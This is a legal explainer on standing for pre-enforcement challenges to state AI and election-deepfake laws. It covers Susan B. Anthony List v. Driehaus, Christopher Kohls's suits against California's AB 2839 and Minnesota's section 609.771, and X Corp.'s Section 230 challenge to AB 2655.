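# Standing to challenge state AI laws before they are enforced

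## Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus and the credible-threat test

In the United States, a person or company that thinks a law is unconstitutional can sometimes sue to block it before anyone has enforced it. Several of these suits, called pre-enforcement challenges, have targeted state laws on artificial intelligence. Christopher Kohls, who posts AI-generated political parodies, sued over California and Minnesota laws on election deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic or altered media showing people saying or doing things they did not say or do. The AI developer xAI has sued California, Colorado and Minnesota, and online platforms and their trade associations have also brought challenges.

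A plaintiff must show standing before a federal court will decide whether any of these laws is valid. Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to "Cases" and "Controversies", and judges have interpreted those words to require three things. The plaintiff must have an injury in fact, meaning a concrete harm to that plaintiff that has happened or is imminent. The defendant's conduct must have caused the harm. And a ruling for the plaintiff must be likely to remedy it. The plaintiff bears the burden of showing standing throughout the case, at first with allegations and later with evidence.

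When the defendant is the official who would enforce the law, causation and remedy are rarely hard to show, because the threatened penalty comes from that official and an order against the official would lift it. The dispute is over injury, because nobody has yet fined or arrested the plaintiff. Courts have answered that the plaintiff already has to choose between risking the penalty and giving up the conduct, and that if the Constitution protects the conduct, giving it up is itself a loss. In *Steffel v. Thompson* (1974), police threatened to arrest two men for handing out leaflets against the Vietnam War. One stayed, and the police arrested him. The other left, and the Supreme Court held that he could challenge the trespass law without first being arrested.

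Courts now cite the Supreme Court's decision in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014) for this rule. The case began with a campaign billboard in Ohio.

### The billboard and the elections commission

Ohio made it a crime to make a knowingly false statement about a candidate's voting record during a campaign, or to spread a false statement about a candidate while knowing it was false or not caring whether it was. A first conviction carried up to six months in jail and a $5,000 fine. An offender convicted a second time lost the right to vote. Anyone who knew of a violation could complain to the Ohio Elections Commission. If the complaint came shortly before an election, a panel had to hold a quick hearing on probable cause. The full Commission then took up the complaint and could subpoena witnesses and documents. If it found a violation, it could refer the matter to a prosecutor.

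In 2010 Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion advocacy group, planned a billboard in Congressman Steve Driehaus's district accusing him of voting for "taxpayer-funded abortion" because he had voted for the Affordable Care Act. Driehaus's lawyer threatened legal action, and the billboard's owner refused to put it up. On October 4, 29 days before the election, Driehaus complained to the Commission. Ten days later a panel found probable cause by two votes to one. Driehaus demanded to depose three of the group's employees and to see its communications with allied organisations and members of Congress.

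The group sued in federal court on October 18. The court paused the suit during the Commission proceeding, and the two sides agreed to postpone the Commission's full hearing until after the election. Driehaus lost and withdrew his Commission complaint. The group continued its suit, saying it intended to make similar statements in later elections. The court consolidated the suit with one by a second organisation, the Coalition Opposed to Additional Spending and Taxes (COAST), which had held back its own mass e-mail about Driehaus after seeing what happened to the first group.

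The district court dismissed both suits, and the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit affirmed. The appeals judges reasoned that the Commission had never finally found a violation, that nobody could say who would complain next time (Driehaus had gone to Africa with the Peace Corps), and that the group did not claim it planned to lie. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed on June 16, 2014, in an opinion by Justice Clarence Thomas. The Court decided only that the injury was sufficient, and left the other elements of standing and the validity of the Ohio law to the lower courts. According to *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus (2014)*, David Hudson's entry in Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia, the district court struck the law down later that year. The Sixth Circuit agreed in 2016, more than five years after the election in which the group had wanted the billboard.

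### The parts of the test

Justice Thomas took the test from *Babbitt v. Farm Workers* (1979). A plaintiff shows injury by alleging that it intends to engage in conduct "arguably affected with a constitutional interest, but proscribed by a statute", and that it faces a credible threat of prosecution under that statute.

Both groups met the intention requirement by specifying the statements they planned to make about candidates who supported the health care law. Those statements were political speech, so they clearly involved a constitutional interest. The conduct also had to be arguably proscribed, meaning that the law covered it on a reasonable reading, even if a court might ultimately disagree. The Ohio statute covered statements about a candidate's votes, and a Commission panel had already found probable cause over a similar statement. The state cited *Golden v. Zwickler* (1969), in which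 a man who wanted to leaflet against one congressman lost his case after the congressman left office. Thomas answered that the groups objected to everyone who had backed the health care law, so it did not matter whether Driehaus ran again.

The group could face a proceeding even though it insisted that its statements were true. The Sixth Circuit had, with some reason, counted that insistence against the group, because the statute punished only false statements made knowingly or recklessly. But the Ohio Elections Commission panel had already found probable cause despite the group's sincerity. A speaker's exposure to a proceeding depends on how officials and opponents view the speech. The Court added that no precedent requires plaintiffs to confess to a planned violation in order to challenge a law. A contrary rule would let only those willing to admit guilt in a public filing sue. In *Babbitt*,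 farm workers who ran consumer boycott campaigns had challenged a ban on untruthful publicity while denying any plan to spread untruths. They argued that some errors are inevitable in open debate, and the Court let them sue.

The lower courts had objected that the case was not ripe, meaning that the dispute was not developed enough for a court to decide. Thomas treated standing and ripeness as the same question in this case. The Sixth Circuit had also weighed two "prudential" factors, whether the issue was fit for decision and whether delay would cause hardship. The Court doubted that judges may turn away a case within their jurisdiction on such grounds, but it did not decide whether they may, because both factors favoured the groups. The constitutional question was purely legal, and waiting would force the groups to stay silent or risk prosecution.

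### What makes a threat credible

Most later disputes are about whether there is a credible threat, meaning a realistic prospect that someone will enforce the law against what the plaintiff intends to do. The Court relied first on past enforcement. An earlier complaint against the same speaker over the same kind of speech was good evidence that another would follow, and the Commission handled some 20 to 80 false-statement complaints a year. The Court also considered who could file a complaint. Prosecutors are bound by guidelines and ethical duties, but Ohio also allowed complaints from political opponents, who could time them for the last weeks of a campaign. The Court counted the Commission's proceedings as a burden in themselves, but declined to decide whether they would have been enough for standing without the added threat of criminal prosecution.

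Finally, the Court considered that Ohio had made no disavowal, which is an official's statement that the law will not be enforced against the plaintiff or the conduct in question. The Court had reasoned the same way in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The plaintiffs in that case wanted to resume helping groups that the government had designated as terrorist organisations, so they challenged the federal ban on material support. The government had charged about 150 people under that law and would not rule out charging the plaintiffs.

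A new law has no enforcement history, which makes that factor difficult for its challengers. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* criticised the opinion for favouring repeat players. A group formed to oppose one candidate in one election has no past complaints against it and no plans for the next cycle, though it faces the same penalty for the same words. The comment proposed that courts look instead at enforcement against similar speakers, as the Court did in *Steffel* when it considered the arrest of the plaintiff's companion. The criticism is fair about the opinion's emphasis but looks weaker as a prediction, since COAST established standing largely because of a proceeding against another speaker, although it too had faced the Commission before.

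A recent appeal involved enforcement that had begun and then apparently paused. Minnesota forbids people to transmit, within 60 days of an election, information they know is materially false and intend to use to keep someone from voting. The Minnesota Voters Alliance contends that the state constitution bars felons on supervised release from voting, although a state statute lets them. It sued the attorney general and a county attorney to protect its right to keep arguing this. Anoka County responded with a counterclaim seeking damages and an order restraining the group, and later appeared to put the counterclaim on hold.

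Writing for the Eighth Circuit in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*, Judge Stras (2026) concluded on August 20 that the pause made no difference. The group had already suffered an actual injury by spending time and money defending against the counterclaim. It also faced an imminent injury, because nothing stopped the county from changing its mind again, and a court could then restrain the group or make it pay. A pause, unlike a disavowal, leaves the official free to enforce the law later. The state had also argued throughout the case that the First Amendment does not protect what the group had already published. Part of the injury arose from the lawsuit itself, since the county filed its counterclaim only after the group sued. But the group had amended its complaint to include the counterclaim, and the court judged standing on the amended version. The court then ordered a preliminary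 injunction, which blocks enforcement while the case proceeds.

Stras described the circuit's requirements as lenient, at least at that early stage, but standing can still be an obstacle in other circuits. A week earlier, the Seventh Circuit had ruled against four Indiana professors who objected to a state "intellectual diversity" law. According to ISBA's *McDonald v. Trustees of Indiana University* (2026), a case summary from the Illinois State Bar Association, there was no evidence that the professors faced a credible threat or that the law had reasonably chilled their speech.

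### The Supreme Court's decisions of 2026

The Supreme Court returned to the test twice in the spring of 2026 and left it unchanged. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on March 31, the Colorado counsellor Kaley Chiles challenged a ban on "conversion therapy" for minors as applied to counselling that consists only of talk. Colorado argued late in the case that its law was narrower than Chiles feared. The justices gave that reading little weight because it left much of the statute's wording with no effect and seemed to contradict the state's earlier position. In a footnote on the credible threat, they noted that Colorado had fought the suit through three courts over three years and had declined at oral argument to disavow enforcement against Chiles. Citing *Driehaus*, they said that precedent required no more. They pointed to no past proceeding against Chiles, which matters a good deal for challenges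 to laws too new to have been enforced. When a state defends its statute hard and refuses to rule out enforcing it, that conduct provides much of the plaintiff's evidence of a credible threat.

The Supreme Court decided *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* on April 29. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed a religious nonprofit in 2023 for information about its donors, according to a law firm's note, Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026). The nonprofit argued that the demand was already driving donors away and that it faced a credible threat of enforcement if it refused to comply. Justice Neil Gorsuch's unanimous opinion, quoted at length in Reason's *Unanimous Supreme Court Affirms Standing to Challenge Subpoena*, restated the *Driehaus* rule but decided the case on the first argument alone. The decision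 therefore adds little to the law on future threats, but it helps anyone who can show that an official demand is already harming them. The nonprofit had standing even though no state court had yet ordered it to comply, as King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) points out.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a state fines chatbot makers $10,000 for each answer they send a resident without a label saying that a machine wrote it. One company's chatbot sends residents 500 unlabelled answers a day, and the company plans to continue because it objects to attaching a message written by the state. The attorney general, who alone can enforce the law, has sent warning letters to two competitors and will not say whether this company is next.

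The company has standing. It intends to keep sending unlabelled answers, which the statute covers on its face. A rule requiring certain words to accompany written text arguably implicates the First Amendment, even if a court later upholds the rule. The letters and the refusal to disavow enforcement make the threat credible, and the company's exposure is $5 million a day. An order against the attorney general would remove that exposure.

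The company would lose standing if the statute exempted chatbots with fewer than a million users and this one had 40,000. It would still dislike the law, and the attorney general would still be sending letters to others, but the law would no longer arguably proscribe anything the company does. Other changes would affect standing much less. If the company maintained that a small robot icon beside each answer already satisfied the law, it would be like the group in the Ohio case that insisted its statements were true. If the attorney general merely stopped sending letters for a while, that would be like Anoka County's pause.

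In *AZ Alliance for Retired Americans v. Mayes* (August 2026), the Ninth Circuit held that organisations that register and educate voters had standing to challenge a felony provision that arguably banned their own work. They lacked standing to challenge a provision of the same law on cancelling registrations, because they had not clearly shown that it interfered with what they do.

### People who fear someone else's AI system

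The test serves people whom a law restrains. Someone who wants more restraint on others, or who fears harm from a third party's AI system, cannot use it because no statute threatens them with a penalty. They must prove an imminent personal harm in some other way, and two Supreme Court decisions make that hard. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), conservation groups objected that the government was not applying endangered-species protections to projects abroad. The Court held that members who hoped to revisit the animals' habitats some day, but had no definite plans, had no imminent injury. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups feared that the government would intercept their conversations with foreign contacts. They had no evidence that it had done so, and the Court required a threatened injury to be "certainly impending". A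 footnote in *Clapper* also recognised a "substantial risk" of harm as enough in some cases, and *Driehaus* repeated both phrases without choosing between them.

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate in Hawaii, sued to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted safety measures. In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii applied these precedents and dismissed the complaint. The complaint predicted that AI could disrupt jobs and tourism, spread misinformation and misrepresent Hawaiian culture, but the judge found each of these possibilities too speculative and too general. They would affect Hunt no differently from any other resident, and expertise in AI safety did not give Hunt a personal stake. The judge also found that an order against OpenAI would not remedy the predicted harms, because comparable systems from other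 companies would still run in Hawaii. The judge allowed Hunt to amend most of the claims.

A developer can therefore challenge a statute in federal court by showing a plausible fear of a fine, while a person who fears the developer's product must come close to proving that it will harm them in particular. The law professor Cass Sunstein criticised this asymmetry in *What's Standing After Lujan?* (1992). He argued that Article III does not mention injury, and that older English and American practice let people sue to enforce the law without one. In his view, the injury requirement favours the objects of regulation over its intended beneficiaries, and Congress should be free to give the beneficiaries a right to sue. Antonin Scalia, who later wrote the *Lujan* opinion, had defended the asymmetry as an appeals judge in *The Doctrine of Standing as an Essential Element of the Separation of Powers*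 (1983). He argued that courts exist to protect individuals against what the majority imposes on them. A person who complains that the government regulates others too little shares that complaint with the general public, he reasoned, and should take it to legislators and the executive.

Part of the gap is only a matter of proof, because a fine is written into a statute, whereas a harm from AI has to be forecast. Sunstein's objection still stands, because he disputes whether the Constitution requires proof of personal injury at all. Scalia's defence fits suits against the government better than suits like Hunt's, because a nuisance or product-liability claim against a company does not ask a judge to direct how officials enforce the law. Firms are also not the only plaintiffs to benefit from the credible-threat test, whose leading beneficiaries include an anti-abortion group, a counsellor and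 a voters' organisation.

The argument continues in environmental law, where Congress has authorised private "citizen suits" against polluters. Fortune (2026) reports that prominent law firms and companies are pushing to restrict these suits, and that the effort gained federal support in the summer of 2026. People worried about AI have another route, because Article III binds only the federal courts and states may set looser standing rules for their own courts. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that on November 12, 2026, four advocacy groups asked a judge in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court, to stop five leading AI companies from developing or deploying new models.

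## Christopher Kohls's suits over election deepfake laws in California and Minnesota

On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls posted a mock advertisement for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. Kohls earns his living publishing political videos on X and YouTube as "Mr Reagan." In the ad, an AI-generated imitation of Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire" and said Joe Biden had taught her to hide her incompetence. Kohls put the word "PARODY" in the title. Elon Musk shared the video the same day without saying it was a parody, and his post drew more than 100 million views.

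By the end of September, Kohls had sued officials in California and Minnesota over the states' election deepfake laws. A federal judge blocked California's law. In the Minnesota case, the federal courts held that Kohls lacked standing because a video labelled as parody was not a deepfake under that state's definition.

### California's AB 2839

AB 2839 forbids anyone to knowingly and maliciously distribute an election communication containing "materially deceptive" content. The term covers audio or video that someone has intentionally created or altered digitally and that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record. A false depiction of a candidate violates the law if it is reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. False depictions of elected officials, elections officials and voting equipment violate it if they are reasonably likely to undermine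 confidence in an election result.

The ban runs for 120 days before any California election and, except for depictions of candidates, for 60 days afterwards. Kohls's lawyers complained that the law left only 64 days of 2024 free for videos like his, but they wrongly counted the 60 days after each election as banned. The actual gap between the March primary and the next ban was about four months.

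Satire and parody that would otherwise fall under the ban are lawful if they carry a label stating that the material "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". In a video, the label must stay on screen throughout, in type at least as large as any other text. The word "PARODY" in the title of Kohls's video did not satisfy this rule. The video also used large captions for people watching on phones, and his lawyers said the label would not fit on the screen at that size.

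Enforcement does not depend on a prosecutor. According to the California Attorney General's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary* (2025), those who can sue include elections officials, candidates, campaign committees and any "recipient", meaning anyone who sees or hears the content. They can seek damages and a court order to stop further distribution, but must prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence.

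### Standing that California did not dispute

Two days after Kohls posted the video, Governor Gavin Newsom wrote on X that manipulating a voice in such an ad should be illegal, and promised to sign a bill. Legislators then removed an exemption for satire and parody from AB 2839 and replaced it with the label rule. Newsom signed the bill on September 17 and reposted his earlier message, adding that he had just made "this" illegal in California. Kohls sued the same day. He asked for a preliminary injunction the next day, according to the docket reproduced by Pollard (2025) in *Kohls v. Bonta*.

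His lawyers argued for standing in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2024). Kohls wanted to keep the Harris videos online and make more. The law was too new to have an enforcement history, so they cited appellate decisions that presume a state will enforce a recent statute. They offered Newsom's two posts as evidence that the head of the state's executive branch thought the video illegal. Secretary of State Shirley Weber, one of the two defendants, could use her position as an elections official to sue Kohls, and any of Newsom's followers who watched the video could also sue. The lawyers added that the law was already pushing Kohls to censor himself, and that unlawful posts would breach the platforms' terms of service. They argued that the label did not cure the injury because it would force him to deliver a message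 against his will. Theodore Frank (2024), one of those lawyers, also stated in a declaration that Kohls had made at least five videos that AB 2839 could plausibly cover.

The California Attorney General's *Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2024) lists arguments about free speech, vagueness and the breadth of any order, but none about standing. Judge John Mendez therefore addressed standing in one sentence of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), issued on October 2. He wrote that Kohls's content was subject to the threat of enforcement and that the defendants did not dispute his standing. Federal judges must check their own jurisdiction even when nobody objects, so the state's failure to object could not create standing, but it did mean that the court did not examine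 Kohls's evidence closely.

Mendez also found that Kohls would probably win a facial challenge, a claim that a law is invalid in general and not just as applied to one person. AB 2839 restricted political speech based on its content, so the state had to use the least restrictive means of protecting its elections. Mendez thought that rebuttal by other speakers and existing claims such as defamation would restrict speech less. He left in force only a separate disclosure rule for audio.

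The case ended in the trial court on August 29, 2025, with the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). By then the satirical site The Babylon Bee and the blogger Kelly Chang Rickert had joined Kohls as plaintiffs. This time Mendez struck down the whole statute, including the audio rule. He found that it also discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished deepfakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one. He wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". The order has no section on standing and cites *Driehaus* once, for the point that a law under which almost anyone can complain creates a real risk of malicious suits.

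Newsom's posts were the most striking evidence in Kohls's favour, but they had little effect on the California rulings. Newsom was not a defendant, and Mendez mentioned the first post only as background. The label rule had more effect. The legislature assumed that the ban covered some parody when it required parody to carry a label, and Kohls's video did not carry the required one. Kohls also could not avoid injury by complying, because the rule would have compelled him to speak.

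The state's lawyers further weakened their position by never settling what the law covered. In 2024 they wrote that a voter who saw the Harris video could have thought it real. In 2025 they argued that AB 2839 normally doesn't cover parody, because nobody takes a *Saturday Night Live* sketch for a record of real events. When Mendez asked at the August hearing whether the law covered the Harris video, the state's lawyer took no position. Mendez treated that answer as a sign that the law was unconstitutionally vague. It would have been equally damaging in a dispute over standing, because a speaker can hardly be sure of avoiding enforcement if the state's lawyer won't say whether the law applies. The Supreme Court later counted a similar refusal against Colorado in *Chiles*.

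### Private lawsuits and the reach of an injunction

The two California orders protect different groups of people. In 2024 Mendez barred Weber and Attorney General Rob Bonta from enforcing nearly all of AB 2839, without limiting the order to Kohls. In 2025 he permanently barred them from enforcing any of it, but only "against the named Plaintiffs". Mendez did not explain the narrower wording, but two months earlier the Supreme Court had held in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that federal judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need. Another parodist could cite Mendez's reasoning but could not ask a court to hold Bonta or Weber in contempt for suing under AB 2839.

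California did not appeal the preliminary injunction. It appealed on September 19, 2025, after the final rulings, but the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's case page, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), describes the briefs as concerning AB 2655, a companion law on large platforms. California appears not to have appealed the judgment on AB 2839.

That judgment does not fully protect even Kohls. It binds only Bonta, Weber, their staff and anyone acting in concert with them, so a voter who sees one of his videos and independently decides to sue is not bound. The Supreme Court faced the same problem in *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021). Texas had banned most abortions after about six weeks and left enforcement to private people, who could sue anyone who performed or assisted an abortion and seek at least $10,000. Clinics sued in advance to block the law, but the Court let them proceed only against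 certain licensing officials. They could not sue state judges and clerks to stop them from hearing cases, or the attorney general, who had no power to enforce the ban. Justice Gorsuch wrote that even if the attorney general had that power, a court could not use it to enjoin every unnamed private person who might sue. The justices agreed that the clinics also lacked standing against the one private individual they had named, who swore that he had no plan to sue them.

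AB 2839 differs from the Texas law because elections officials can enforce it too, so Kohls had at least one proper defendant in Weber. An order against her removes part of the threat, which is enough for standing. But the order does not bind the viewers his lawyers cited to make the threat look larger. This problem was smaller under the Ohio law in *Driehaus*, because private complaints had to go through a state commission, which a court could restrain. Under AB 2839, a viewer can go directly to a state court. Kohls would then have to raise the First Amendment as a defence, and a California judge could follow Mendez's opinion but would not have to.

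### Minnesota's section 609.771

Minnesota's law is a criminal statute, and it is older than California's. Section 609.771, enacted in May 2023, makes it a crime to disseminate a deepfake, or to contract to do so, if four conditions hold:

- The person knows that the item is a deepfake or recklessly disregards the fact.
- The individual depicted has not consented.
- The person intends to injure a candidate or influence an election.
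- The dissemination falls within a set period. The original law covered the 90 days before an election. A 2024 amendment extended it to the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and to the time after absentee voting begins.

A deepfake must be realistic enough to convince a reasonable person that the individual said or did what it shows. It must also have been produced substantially by technical means rather than by a human impersonator. The statute has no parody exception and no labeling provision. The basic penalty is up to 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine, rising to five years and $10,000 in aggravated cases. Since 2024, a convicted candidate for state or local office also forfeits the nomination or the office. The attorney general, county and city attorneys, the person depicted and an injured candidate can all seek an injunction against the person responsible.

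Kohls sued on September 27, 2024, with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reposted Musk's copy of the Harris video. The defendants were Attorney General Keith Ellison and Chad Larson, the county attorney where Franson lives. Unlike California, they contested standing and argued that neither plaintiff had done anything the statute even arguably prohibited.

Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota accepted that argument for Kohls and rejected it for Franson in her *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). The Eighth Circuit affirmed on February 9, 2026. Chief Judge Colloton (2026), writing for the court in *Kohls v. Ellison*, reasoned that the word "parody" signals that a video's statements should not be taken as fact, so a reasonable person would not believe that Harris had really spoken the words. He concluded that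 a labelled video was therefore not a deepfake and that Kohls faced no threat from the law.

Kohls also argued that he posted some videos without labels, but he had given the trial court no evidence of any. He further argued that the law would reduce his income by discouraging other people from sharing his work. A plaintiff can base standing on the reactions of third parties, but must show that those reactions are a predictable effect of the law. The evidence showed that users had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times, and Kohls had not identified anyone whom section 609.771 had deterred from sharing his work, or any income he had lost as a result. Statements from Minnesota users who had decided not to share a video, with records of falling payments, might have provided that evidence.

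Franson's post carried no label, and the judges held that the statute arguably covered it. The officials replied that nobody could take the script seriously even without a label. Colloton cited their own expert's testimony that users often cannot tell whether a deepfake is real. He also noted that a sitting governor and a sitting senator, whom Provinzino's order identifies as Newsom and Amy Klobuchar, had taken the video for a realistic one. Newsom's condemnation therefore helped a plaintiff more in Minnesota than it had in California.

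Larson stated in a declaration that he was not investigating anyone and had no present intention of threatening enforcement. Provinzino gave the declaration no weight because it did not bind him and so did not amount to a disavowal.

### Actual and arguable coverage

In the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Kohls's lawyers asked the full Eighth Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the three-judge panel had applied the wrong test. Under *Driehaus*, a court considers whether a law arguably proscribes the plaintiff's conduct, but the panel had decided that this law did not in fact proscribe it. They traced the error to *Christian Action League v. Freeman* (2022), in which a divided panel of the same court had asked whether the statute criminalised the plaintiff's plans. They noted that other circuits are less strict. The Ninth, which covers California,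 accepts a plaintiff's reading of a statute if it is arguable.

They also defended their own reading, arguing that the definition depends on how realistic the recording is and that a title displayed beside a recording does not make the imitated voice less convincing. The word "PARODY" appeared on the YouTube page but not in the video. The panel had accepted that the same recording was arguably a deepfake when Franson posted it.

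The panel answered briefly that the statute's test is what a reasonable person would believe, and people form beliefs from everything they see, including a title. If the label makes belief unreasonable, the statute does not apply. Colloton also stressed that the case was at the preliminary injunction stage, where a plaintiff must make a "clear showing" that he will probably prove every part of standing, as the Supreme Court held in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024).

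That burden explains why the panel would not accept unsupported statements about unlabelled videos or deterred sharers, but it explains the ruling on labelled videos less well. Kohls only had to show clearly that the statute arguably covered his work, and it seems lawyers could reasonably differ on whether a title changes how realistic a "video recording" is. Mendez found that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for authentic ones, under a California definition that also depends on a reasonable person. The petition has the better argument on the meaning of "arguably".

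The result is easier to defend as a ruling that Kohls faced no credible threat of enforcement. In *Driehaus* a state panel had already found probable cause against the speaker. No Minnesota official had accused Kohls of anything, and the state's lawyers had told two courts that his videos were lawful. Minnesota also had no labeling rule implying that its ban covered parody. The Eighth Circuit denied rehearing, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's case page, *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024).

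### Franson's delay

Franson had standing, but the court denied her a preliminary injunction. She asked for one on October 11, 2024, more than sixteen months after Minnesota enacted the law, which she had voted for. A preliminary injunction is meant to prevent irreparable harm while a case proceeds, and Judge Provinzino concluded that someone facing urgent harm would not have waited so long. The judge did not rule on whether the law was constitutional.

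On appeal, Franson argued that her delay should be measured from the 2024 amendment. Colloton replied that the amendment had changed the periods and penalties but not the ban on the videos she wanted to share. She also argued that there had been no federal elections in 2023. There had been state and local ones, however, and she had claimed a general practice of posting such videos. She then relied on the Supreme Court's statement that losing First Amendment freedoms even briefly is an irreparable injury, but the panel held that speakers must still act with reasonable diligence.

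In the rehearing petition, the lawyers argued that a law against criticising the government does as much harm in its tenth year as in its first, and that delay should count only when it has become too late for a court to prevent the harm. That is a fair criticism of treating delay as decisive, since the threat to Franson's next post had not diminished. But she was asking for an emergency order before a full hearing, and she gave the court no convincing reason why the emergency had begun in October 2024. Provinzino also pointed out that Kohls had acted faster in California, where he sought relief as soon as the governor signed the bill.

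Franson can still win a permanent injunction at the end of the case despite the delay. The appeal delayed the plaintiffs' case by another year because they agreed to pause the trial court proceedings until the Eighth Circuit ruled. Their counsel said they wanted guidance on the constitutional claims, and Colloton replied that the court does not give unnecessary guidance.

### How far a ruling of no standing protects a speaker

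Kohls lost in Minnesota because three appellate judges concluded that his labelled videos were legal. That conclusion is useful to a speaker who wants to know whether a post could lead to jail. Kohls can show the opinion to a platform, an advertiser or a prosecutor, and he can stay within it by continuing to label his videos. Ellison and Larson would also look inconsistent if they charged him over a labelled video. Judicial estoppel can stop a party that won on one position from later taking the opposite one, although courts are reluctant to apply it to governments.

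The protection is much weaker than an injunction because no order forbids anyone to prosecute Kohls. Ellison and Larson were the only defendants, but Minnesota has 87 county attorneys, and a politician depicted in a video can seek an injunction without involving any of these officials. The Minnesota Supreme Court has final authority over the meaning of Minnesota statutes, so state judges could read section 609.771 differently from the Eighth Circuit. The legislature could also amend the definition to cover labelled parody. A defendant charged after relying on the federal opinion could argue that the state had given no fair warning, but would have to do so in a criminal case, which a pre-enforcement challenge is meant to avoid.

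The ruling also does not help people who repost a video without its label, as Musk and Franson did, and Kohls depends on such people for much of his audience. The Eighth Circuit left him free to return with better evidence, and the trial court was holding the case for possible coordination with X Corp.'s challenge to the same statute.

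## X Corp. and NetChoice: when platforms and their trade association may sue

X Corp. owns the platform on which Elon Musk and Mary Franson shared the Harris video, and it has challenged election deepfake laws in the same two states as Kohls. In both states it relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. X defeated a California law with that argument in August 2025. Four months later, a judge in Minnesota declined to consider the argument because X lacked standing. The California law placed duties directly on large platforms, whereas the Minnesota law punishes people who share a deepfake in order to affect an election, and X had not shown that it shares deepfakes for that purpose.

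### Duties on platforms in California

Governor Newsom signed AB 2655 on the same day as AB 2839, the law that Kohls later overturned. *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) sets out the requirements of AB 2655, which applied to platforms with at least a million California users in the previous twelve months. A platform had to give Californians an easy way to report deceptive election content and had to answer each report within 36 hours. It had to remove the content within 72 hours of the report if the content met the statutory definition and the platform knew this or recklessly disregarded it. The removal duty covered posts from the 120 days before an election. Earlier posts, up to six months before the election, needed a label instead.

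AB 2655 allowed candidates and officials who disagreed with a platform's response to sue for a court order. The attorney general and district and city attorneys could also seek one, but the law did not let anyone sue a platform for removing too much.

These duties injured X regardless of its motives. It would have had to build the reporting system, train reviewers to recognise parody and defend their decisions in court. By X's count, the law covered at least 866 candidates in the 2026 elections, and X's users publish about 170 billion posts a year. The removal duty required knowledge or recklessness, but not intent to influence an election, and a user's report could supply the knowledge. According to X, the state's appeal contests only whether AB 2655 treats platforms as publishers, so standing is not in dispute on appeal.

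Section 230 bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of information that someone else provided, and it overrides inconsistent state laws. Judge Mendez, who also decided Kohls's case, ruled from the bench on August 5, 2025 that Section 230 preempted AB 2655. He reasoned that publishers decide whether to take content down, that adding a label resembles editing, and that the law's reporting system served its removal and labeling requirements. He also found that AB 2655 conflicted with a part of Section 230 that protects companies from liability for giving users the technical means to restrict objectionable material. The state senate's judiciary committee had said that a Section 230 challenge was likely.

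On appeal, California argues that AB 2655 leaves platforms no discretion, so they do not act as publishers when they obey it. X replies that a platform would still have to judge whether each reported video met the definition, and that a state imposes a publisher's liability when it overrides a platform's decision to keep a post up. California also describes the duty as a general one to follow the law. Every statute creates that duty, so this argument would exempt all statutory claims from Section 230, but the Ninth Circuit has already applied Section 230 to such claims. The state has a stronger argument that platforms need not monitor their users' posts, because some Ninth Circuit decisions have focused on monitoring. X answers that Section 230 also covers other publishing duties, and that AB 2655 does require some monitoring, because platforms must find and remove copies of content they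 have already taken down.

X avoided the harder constitutional argument by relying on Section 230, so it did not have to prove that deepfakes are protected speech or that a narrower law would have worked. But Section 230 covers only content that others provide, so Kohls could not have used it for his own videos.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), issued on August 20, bars Attorney General Bonta and Secretary of State Weber from enforcing the law against X and Rumble, a video platform that had also sued. Judge Mendez did not rule on the platforms' First Amendment claims. Kohls and the other content creators then agreed that he need not rule on theirs either, and in return the state promised not to enforce AB 2655 against any platform. The court's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655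 Enforcement* (2025) made that promise a court order and named Facebook, Instagram and YouTube as examples of the platforms covered.

So companies that had never sued gained protection, but their protection is less secure than X's. The agreement ends if an appellate court vacates the judgment. Neither order names the candidates, district attorneys and city attorneys who can also sue under AB 2655.

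X filed its appeal brief on March 11, 2026, and NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, filed a brief in support. The Ninth Circuit appears not to have ruled yet. If it rejects the Section 230 argument, the First Amendment claims that Mendez set aside will matter again.

### Minnesota's intent requirement

X sued Attorney General Ellison on April 23, 2025 (docket at PacerMonitor, 2025). In July the court paused X's constitutional claims until the Eighth Circuit decided Kohls's appeal, but let the Section 230 claim go ahead (Internet Cases, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*). X then asked for a declaration that Section 230 overrides the Minnesota law. On December 2, Judge Provinzino, who had earlier ruled against Kohls and Franson, held that X lacked standing to make that claim.

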